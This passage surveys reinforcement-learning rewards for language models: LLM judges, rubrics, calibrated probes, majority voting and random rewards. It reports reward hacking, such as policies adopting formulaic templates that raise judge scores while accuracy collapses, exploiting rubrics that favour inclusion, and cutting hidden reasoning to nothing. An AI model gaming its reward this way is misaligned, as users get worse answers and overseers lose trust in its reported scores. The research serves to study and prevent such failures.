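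Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward". *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes on the model, reports that maths, code and logic puzzles keep pass/fail rewards. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model judges its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against internal rubrics.

*GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models that score outcomes, and generative reward models. Its developers also found that a model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, depended on both the judge and its prompt, and that open-source judges could introduce systematic bias. All three developers still use programmatic checks, so their practice supports adding judges to labels more than replacing labels with judges.

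### Hiding the answer key from the judge

In mathematics, researchers can measure how much is lost without labels by hiding the answer key during training and then using it to test the policy. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, with a 4-billion-parameter base model and the school-level problems of GSM8K. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem. For each solution, an evaluator read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 give rewards of −0.11, −0.69 and −4.6, respectively.

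In the main experiment, the policy being trained was also the judge, so the judge changed during training. A comparison run differed only in its reward, which came from the answer key. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90% with both rewards, and the learning curves stayed close together over six trials. Part of the rise may have come from learning to put the answer in the required box. GSM8K is also easy enough for a small model to recognise many wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to problems near the limit of the judge's ability.

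When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the policy found templates that most of the evaluators approved.

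*Judging the Judges* (2026) had more success with several judges. It discarded cases on which they disagreed and used their confidence to grade the rest. The resulting policy beat every version trained with one judge, both on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and on GPQA-Diamond. These experiments used a single 4-billion-parameter policy. Disagreement is informative only when the judges make different mistakes, and in the GSM8K experiment they made the same ones once the policy had found its templates.

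A few labels helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They conclude that judge rewards work best as a complement to verifiable ones.

Their other experiments support the claim that a judge can reward things that an answer key can't. In one experiment, the policies received the correct answer with each problem during training, but at test time the researchers replaced it with a random wrong answer. Policies trained with the answer key, or with a judge asked about correctness, mostly argued for the wrong answer. A third policy, trained with a judge asked whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, ignored the wrong answer and solved more than 80% of the problems.

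Another experiment combined a label reward with a reward from a judge asked whether the supplied text supported the answer. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts common knowledge, the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for the label reward alone. But average accuracy on the reading tasks used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Most of that loss came from one dataset, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Adding an aim to the reward can therefore lower accuracy on the training tasks, even when the judge's question looks harmless.

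### What training against a judge can erase

Raj and colleagues, who develop models for Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI, trained an experimental model against a 26-billion-parameter judge of general helpfulness. The model's score rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Translation got much worse. When translating from an Indian language into English, the model often copied the source text, and the share of outputs in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The reward included a separate term for script consistency, but this evidently didn't protect translation into English. Scores on questions that ask for a short passage from a text fell by 24 to 38 points. The model still found the answer about as often, but it put the answer in a full sentence, which the scoring method penalises.

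Verifiable rewards caused similar damage. When the same team trained its released model with verifiable rewards that didn't require the requested language, the share of Indian-language extraction questions answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In both cases, optimisation removed a behaviour that the reward didn't require. This may be harder to notice with a general judge, because "helpfulness" appears to cover everything.

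The hidden reasoning was another weak point because the judge saw only the final answer. To control length, the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group. The average length then fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. They next tried a target range, but it still cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous limit.

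The team also tried to restore some rigour by scoring 30% of the prompts with pass/fail checks. A group of 16 attempts at a problem provides no training signal if they all get the same result, which happens with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶ when the policy solves the problem with probability p. For a problem it solves 95% of the time, this is 44%. Training discarded 35–49% of the checked groups but none of the judged ones, so the intended 70:30 mixture of judged and checked prompts became roughly 80:20. The team stopped the run after 30 steps.

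Distillation worked better. The developers trained the damaged model to match the output probabilities of the version from before judge training, which recovered 81% of the losses on six affected benchmarks and kept most of the gains. Distillation also lowered some other scores, including instruction-following and school-level maths in Indian languages.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

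Suppose a rubric for a medical question includes the criterion "lists the drug's side effects". A judge that gives credit to an output listing none has misapplied the criterion. But if an output lists ten side effects and three are invented, a judge that applies the criterion exactly still gives full credit, because the rubric is flawed.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two problems separately. Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different developers took no part in training. On outputs sampled before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge.

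To measure judge error, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

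Using the strong judge did not solve the second problem. When the panel compared medical replies using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

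The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The doctors' rubrics in HealthBench are also imbalanced, but less so, with 76.1% of their weight rewarding inclusion.

The link between this imbalance and the decline in quality is only a correlation, and each training configuration ran once. The judges that preferred the original model were also language models, not doctors. Even so, the same models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, which is hard to explain by judge error alone.

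Better rubrics can improve the trained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained with rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix the quality of the rubric with the quality of the model applying it. It instead measures the rubric's text directly. It planted known defects in expert rubrics and could identify each one from those measurements, but it does not establish how much such defects affect the trained policy.

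### A small judge that trained a better policy

A rubric with eight criteria can require eight judgements for every output, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is a large model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a judge that needs less compute, called a probe. A small language model processes the prompt, the output and one criterion, and a linear classifier uses the model's internal activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the output meets the criterion. The model doesn't write a verdict.

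The researchers used different judges to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, then had GPT-4o score the results against rubrics. The "agreement" column shows how closely each judge matched GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, measured by macro-F1, which counts met and unmet criteria equally.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
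| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6-billion-parameter probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter judge that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy and used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the judge that wrote verdicts. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter, because judging ran in parallel and other steps took most of the time. The larger probes agreed with GPT-4o more often but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes' scores bunched near the extremes, leaving GRPO with smaller differences to learn from.

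The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, and GPT-4o also graded the final policies. The judge that wrote verdicts had no such training. In a blind check, human reviewers preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained by the larger judge. The probe-trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The probe used to train it needed 3,766 labelled verdicts, which cost about $2.43.

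## The case for spending labels on the judge

A middle view between rewarding against labels and relying on a judge alone is that developers should use the labels they have to train the judge, calibrate its scores or correct it as training goes on. The judge can then reward the policy on tasks that have no labels. Rentschler and Roberts's GSM8K experiment, in which a tenth of the answers kept the policy's accuracy stable, gave some reason for optimism about this approach.

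### How a judge earns its own reward

Developers can train a judge with the same reinforcement learning loop they use for a policy. The judge reads a prompt and one or two outputs, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. A program then returns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Judging therefore has a checkable answer even when the original prompt, such as a request for a poem, doesn't. In that case, the program checks whether the judge chose the poem that people preferred.

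Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime. One output answers "No, 7 × 13 = 91", the other answers "Yes, no small number divides it", and the label marks the first as better. The judge samples eight verdicts, and six choose the correct output. Under GRPO, those six get an advantage of +0.58 each and the other two get −1.73 each. The update reinforces both the six correct verdicts and the reasoning that led to them.

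Some labels are scores rather than choices, and a reward that only checks for an exact match ignores how far a wrong answer is from the label. If the label is 5, a judge that answers 4 earns as little as one that answers 1. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared error instead, which is 1 for the first judge and 16 for the second. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, this raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels by 8.4 points (on a scale of 100) over supervised training.

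*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graded reward from several parts. The judge scores two outputs from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for putting them in the right order and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It can also earn up to 1 point for coming close to the labelled scores, 0.2 for a gap between its scores at least as wide as the labelled gap, and 1 for correct formatting. If the labelled scores are 8 and 5, a judge that answers 7 and 5 earns 3.6, and one that answers 5 and 7 gets −0.5. Removing the closeness and gap rewards lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 75.1 to 70.4 on a test with human labels.

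### How swapping the outputs exposes position bias

Judges that compare two outputs often favour one position over the other. Showing them the same pair in both orders reveals this bias. The table shows the results of this test for four imaginary judges on the question about 91.

| Judge | Choice when the right answer comes first | Choice when it comes second | Reward for each order | Reward if both must be right |
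|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the right answer | First | Second | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first output | First | First | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the second output | Second | Second | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Believes 91 is prime | Second | First | 0 and 0 | 0 |

On a test that shows each pair once, in random order, a judge that always picks the first output scores about 50%, the same as a coin toss. If the test counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, this judge scores 0% and a coin toss scores 25%.

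*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, measured position bias in Llama 3.1 8B. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the untrained model chose the better output 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on 32.3% of pairs. On the larger PPE Correctness benchmark, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions, it was right in both orders on 30.2%.

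Training with both orders raised the PPE figure to 39.1%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders raised it to 43.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point. A judge that scored each output separately reached 53.8%. It trained on the same pairs and received a reward of 1 when it gave the better output the higher score. The order can't affect such a judge, but it gave both outputs the same score on 9.4% of pairs.

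### What the trained judges achieved

The judges DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 also write out their reasoning and learn from agreement with labels. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a judge called LM-as-RM (a language model as a reward model), then used it to train a policy. The table compares these judges with JudgeLRM and J1. The DeepSeek-GRM figures come from the J1 project, and the RM-R1 score comes from *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

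| Judge | Training data | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7B | 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4 | Graded, for order, closeness and format | 78.3% agreement with human labels (64.0% before training) |
| J1, 70B | 22,000 constructed pairs | 1 for the right verdict | 69.6% on PPE (65.8% before training), 82.7% on RM-Bench |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning, then 237,000 for reinforcement learning | Agreement with the label | 62.2% on PPE, or 65.2% with 32 sampled judgements |
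| RM-R1, 32B | Preference pairs | Agreement with the label | 84.1% on RM-Bench |
| LM-as-RM, 32B | 18,774 answers marked by GPT-OSS-120B | 1 for the right verdict | 81.1% on held-out answers (70.3% before training) |

Few of these labels came from people. For J1, the team deliberately produced the worse output in each pair. For chat prompts, a model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse output. For maths, the team used answers that didn't match the key. This data was cheap to produce, and J1 beat DeepSeek-GRM with less than a tenth as much data. But the 70-billion-parameter model behind J1 already scored 65.8% on PPE before the J1 training, so much of J1's lead came from a stronger starting point.

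LM-as-RM is the only judge in the table with a reported effect on a policy. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably verify. The scores are averages over five maths competitions.

| Source of the reward | Saw the stored answer? | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.7 |
| Best conventional reward model | No | 36.1 |
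| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained as a judge | No | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | No | 41.9 |
| LM-as-RM | No | 43.4 |
| LM-as-RM, version trained with answers | Yes | 43.2 |

Math-Verify did badly partly because the team chose problems it can't handle. On problems it can check, a policy trained with Math-Verify scored 39.6, while one trained with LM-as-RM scored 41.2, even though LM-as-RM wasn't given the answers. This is good evidence for using a large judge with a small policy.

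The evidence for training the judge is weaker. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 11 points but the policy's score by only 1.5, and almost all of that gain came from one competition, HMMT 2024. Across the other four, the average went from 45.7 to 45.9. Access to the stored answers raised the judge's accuracy to 92.4% but didn't improve the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers. Its accuracy barely changed, and the resulting policy was slightly worse than one trained with the untrained version of the judge. A judge this weak may not be able to learn much from labels.

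### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the question about 91, a judge could choose the right output because it contains a formula, assuming that replies with formulas tend to be better. It would receive a reward of 1, and training would reinforce that assumption. The judge would then choose the next wrong answer that contains a formula. With two options, even a guess earns the reward half the time, so bad reasoning is often rewarded.

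*Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges equally likely to reach the right verdict earn the same reward on average, even if only one reasons well. The paper's method therefore scores whether the reasoning is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict. It uses these scores to choose examples for fine-tuning and pairs for DPO. Even when every sampled verdict is right, it can pair a well-reasoned one with a poorly reasoned one.

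Other methods make the reward depend on the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. In *R-Align* (2026), the judge gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model approves its analysis. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the usual 1 or 0 by a score for how well the judge's listed reasons match those of human annotators. That score, average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the annotators gave two reasons and the judge lists four. If the first and third match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the third and fourth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.42. A wrong verdict gets 0 regardless of the reasons. These checks still need a way to compare reasons expressed in different words, usually another model that makes errors of its own.

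Hong and colleagues train the judge on written feedback instead. Each of their preference labels came with a sentence or two from the annotator explaining the choice. During training, the same model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given the prompt and the two outputs, and the teacher is also given the annotator's explanation. The student writes a judgement, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The explanation can therefore affect the specific tokens that set out what to look for, whereas a reward for the verdict treats all tokens alike.

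In one example, the student was comparing two stories and gave an 83% probability to naming originality as a criterion. The annotator had cared about verifiable facts. The teacher, which could see the annotator's explanation, spread its probability over several alternatives, including correctness and fidelity. The researchers found that tokens like this, where the explanation made the model less certain, were the most useful for learning. They dropped the 70% of tokens where the explanation increased certainty most, because they suspected that these taught the judge to memorise particular words.

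The table compares this method with a reward for the verdict alone, using the same 30-billion-parameter model and the same preference data.

| Test | Verdict reward | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 82.5 |

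The gains are largest where the verdict depends on the choice of criterion. In maths, where the criterion is obvious, the verdict reward works as well or better. When no tokens were dropped, the feedback method averaged 80.2, slightly below the verdict reward, so its gain depends on dropping tokens.

The team had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference texts. The feedback-trained judge's picks won 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts. This shows that the feedback-trained judge can choose better outputs from a fixed set. The team didn't use it to train a policy, which would also adapt to the judge during training.

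### A judge calibrated on 1,024 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used labels for a much smaller correction. Their company, FuturixAI, had built the judge from a 27-billion-parameter language model by adding an output layer that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The judge takes a problem and a solution, but not the stored answer, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any reasoning. The researchers ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, which reduces position bias.

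A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. To get closer to this, the researchers fitted two numbers to 1,024 labelled solutions to MATH problems, written by four other models. The reward for a raw probability p is

r = σ(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556)

This turns 0.8 into 0.71 and 0.5 into 0.36, which corrects for overconfidence. The two numbers then stayed fixed throughout training.

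The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems, with eight solutions to each of 32 problems per step. Only the reward differed between runs. One comparison run used random rewards, because Qwen models have sometimes improved even when rewards were random. Another used an ordinary judge with the same 27-billion-parameter model, prompt and calibration labels. This judge's score came from the probabilities of the option letters.

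| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| FuturixAI's judge, calibrated | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, the policy trained with the judge scored about as well as the one trained with the answer key. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better with the judge. Both policies began to write longer solutions, and both gained most on difficult problems. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7% with the judge.

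Throughout the run, the average reward from FuturixAI's judge stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate it. The average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. When a group contained just one correct solution, FuturixAI's judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%.

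That advantage did not clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point gap on MATH500 between the policies trained with the two judges could be chance, and evaluating one of these policies twice gave scores almost a point apart. In 57% of groups, the solutions were all right or all wrong, so a better ranking of right over wrong couldn't help.

It is also unclear how much the labels contributed. The correction never changes which of two solutions gets the higher reward, only how far apart the rewards are. The experiment shows that a judge can match an answer key on these problems, but not that the 1,024 labels were the reason, because no run used the same judge without calibration.

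The judge did less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts and trained on them for 50 steps. For this run, the judge also estimated where the first error occurred, and a wrong solution could earn partial credit of up to half the reward, depending on how late the error came. A ten-step solution with its first error at step seven has made 60% progress. If the judge gives its final answer a 0.2 chance of being correct, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44.

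The policy trained with this reward scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. That difference is within the noise, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower near the end of training, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%. The researchers attribute this to the judge's overconfidence. It gave solutions an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. Its calibration used labels from problems of mixed difficulty and didn't carry over to problems on which most solutions are wrong. Partial credit was probably not the cause, because a third policy trained with both partial credit and the answer key scored 75.7%.

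These results come from one small policy, with one run per reward, on maths alone. The judge was also about 16 times larger than the policy and could probably have solved many of the problems itself. A developer training a frontier model has no judge that much stronger than the policy.

### Judges that learn alongside the policy

A judge trained or calibrated in advance learns from outputs that the policy may later stop producing. Some researchers therefore continue to update the judge with labels while the policy trains.

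*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that is given the stored answer. It relies on the high precision of rule-based checkers. At each step, the judge scores the policy's outputs, and a checker picks out one that is almost certainly correct. An assistant model rewrites this output so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that it is wrong. The judge then learns to score the original above the altered copy.

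With a fixed judge, the rewards climbed to nearly 1 while the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.1% to 30.8%. With the updated judge, the rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to 77.0%. Over five maths benchmarks, the policy averaged 58.0% with the updated judge and 57.5% with the rule-based checker alone. (For the fixed judge, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.) The judge's accuracy on a standard test stayed near 89.7%, so the updates seem to have worked by correcting errors as the policy learned to exploit them, not by making the judge more accurate in general.

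Cooper needs a stored answer for every training problem, though, and a developer who has those answers could use the checker alone and lose only half a point. Cooper makes a judge safer on labelled tasks but doesn't extend the labels to new tasks.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer or playing a text-based game. A label records whether the whole attempt succeeded, and the judge assesses each step three times, giving +1 for progress and −1 for a mistake. The policy's reward for a step is the outcome (+1 or −1) plus the average of the three assessments. The judge's reward for each assessment is that assessment multiplied by the policy's reward for the step.

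Suppose the judge assesses a step three times, as +1, +1 and −1. If the attempt succeeds, the step's reward is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so each favourable assessment receives 1.33 and the unfavourable one receives −1.33. If the attempt fails, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −0.67, so each favourable assessment receives −0.67 and the unfavourable one receives 0.67. The outcome and the average assessment have equal weight, so the step's reward is never positive after a failure. The judge therefore gains nothing by recognising a good step in a failed attempt, and learns mainly to predict how the attempt will end.

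This still helped. In the text-based game AlfWorld, the policy's success rate rose from 39.0% to 51.1% with a fixed judge and to 55.6% with an updated one. On computer tasks, the updated judge added only 1.3 points. The full system, which also adjusts task difficulty, reached 60.2% in AlfWorld and 52.1% on computer tasks.

In a further experiment on computer tasks, Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy using only the trained judge's step assessments. It learned more than a policy rewarded by human-written scripts that check the outcome. This is close to the result the middle view predicts, because the judge was trained on outcome labels and then provided rewards without them. But the experiment used the same kind of task that had supplied the labels.

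### Beyond the labelled tasks

The middle view depends on a judge's skill carrying over from tasks with labels to tasks without them. J1's results by subject cast some doubt on this. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on both maths problems and chat prompts. At 70 billion parameters, training raised its accuracy on maths comparisons from 73.1% to 86.0%, and on programming, which wasn't in the training data, from 59.6% to 66.0%. Its agreement with human preferences rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. People often disagree about which reply is better, so there may have been less room to improve. Learning to spot an altered instruction may also teach a judge little about what people like.

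Calibration also transfers unevenly between subjects. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction fitted on MATH to four other subjects, and it made the judge's probabilities more accurate in all of them. But before correction, answers to which the judge gave a probability above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on general knowledge questions and only 74% of the time on code. A judge that reads a program without running it can't always predict which hidden test will fail. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled programs reduced the error by more than a third, but that requires labels for the new subject, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

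The LM-as-RM experiments leave the same gap. The policy improved in physics after training only on maths, but the judge never scored a physics answer during that training, so the result only shows how well the policy generalises. For open-ended requests, Whitehouse and colleagues used an untrained judge and left the trained version for future work. They also found that judges trained on other models' answers produced worse policies than an untrained judge, even when the subject stayed the same. It is still an open question whether a judge trained on maths and code can be trusted to reward legal advice or essays, and it is hardest to answer for those tasks because there are few labels to test the judge against.

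## The case that outside labels can be left out

If labels are too scarce to test a judge, they may also be too scarce to train one, and some researchers argue that reinforcement learning can do without outside labels. They reason that a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics has probably encountered the methods it needs, even if it often fails to use them. It may solve a problem in three attempts out of ten and fail the rest through a slip, a poor choice of method or a rambling answer. Training then has to make the good attempts more frequent but doesn't have to teach the model anything new, so a crude reward may be enough.

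Leaving out outside labels also has practical appeal. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels become harder to get as models approach or pass the level of human experts.

### Voting in place of an answer key

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it directly to benchmark questions without their answers. The policy samples 64 outputs for a question, and a program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as the label. Outputs with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the 64 outputs. The next time the question comes up, the updated policy's outputs determine the label.

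Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500. On that benchmark, training on majority-vote answers worked nearly as well as training on the true answers to the test questions. The trained policies also beat the original model's majority vote, the apparent upper limit for this method. This is possible because a policy that improves on some questions can produce more accurate votes on others.

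The method worked on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of the voted labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were right, because a wrong output still correctly gets 0 unless it matches the wrong label. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight outputs answer 5, 5, 7, 1, 3, 8, 9 and 11. The vote picks 5, so the two 5s wrongly get 1 and the 7 wrongly gets 0, but the other five outputs correctly get 0.

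| Final answer | Outputs | Reward by vote | Advantage | Reward by answer key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| 1, 3, 8, 9, 11 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

Five of the eight rewards are right even though the label is wrong. That share rises as the wrong answers become more scattered. On AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the original model's outputs. If a wrong label leads to wrong rewards for about a sixth of the outputs, and 63% of labels are wrong, then roughly a tenth of all rewards are wrong, close to the measured figure.

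The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a scorer that gave every output 0 would have been right about 87% of the time on AIME 2024, where the model's initial accuracy was 12.9%. The policy would have learned nothing from that scorer. In the example, the only answer rewarded with 1 is wrong, and the one correct output loses probability. Youden's index for that group is negative (0 − 2/7 = −0.29). The useful signal must therefore come mainly from questions where the vote is right, or from general habits that improve through training on the other questions.

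Voting also throws information away, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A vote of 33 to 31 produces the same label as a vote of 60 to 4. And voting needs short answers that a program can count, so it doesn't work for essays.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Another group of methods computes the reward from the model's own token probabilities, without comparing answers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Entropy is 0.33 if the model gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1, and 0.69 if it gives each 0.5. One common reward is the negative of the average entropy over the output, so confident outputs score higher. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over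 the whole vocabulary.

These rewards assume that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. A model can also increase them without becoming more accurate. He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. One of them multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an output, which favours short answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give less than 0.0001. The policy's outputs became shorter as a result. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

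### Gains from random rewards

The seemingly strongest evidence that the model already has the ability came from training with a reward that carried no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same questions, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| An output gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
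|---|---|
| It matches the true label | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

(This is different from training on labels of which some are randomly flipped, since those still carry information.)

The result didn't carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random, format and wrong-label rewards. The result was also weaker on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, true labels did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

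Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family, which conflicts with the Llama gains that Zuo and colleagues report. Differences in evaluation may explain some of the disagreement. The two teams' MATH-500 scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, before any training were 41.6% and 60.5%, and that 19-point gap is as large as many of the gains in dispute.

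### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that training amplified a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% of its answers contained code.

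To test whether the habit caused the gain, the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the finding that Llama lacks this habit.

Random rewards are as likely to lower an output's probability as to raise it. The proposed explanation for why they can still favour some habits is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so common behaviour has more room to grow. When the researchers switched clipping off in three ways, random rewards gave no dependable improvement over 650 steps, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

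### Remembered questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during pretraining, so they gave models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any question exactly.

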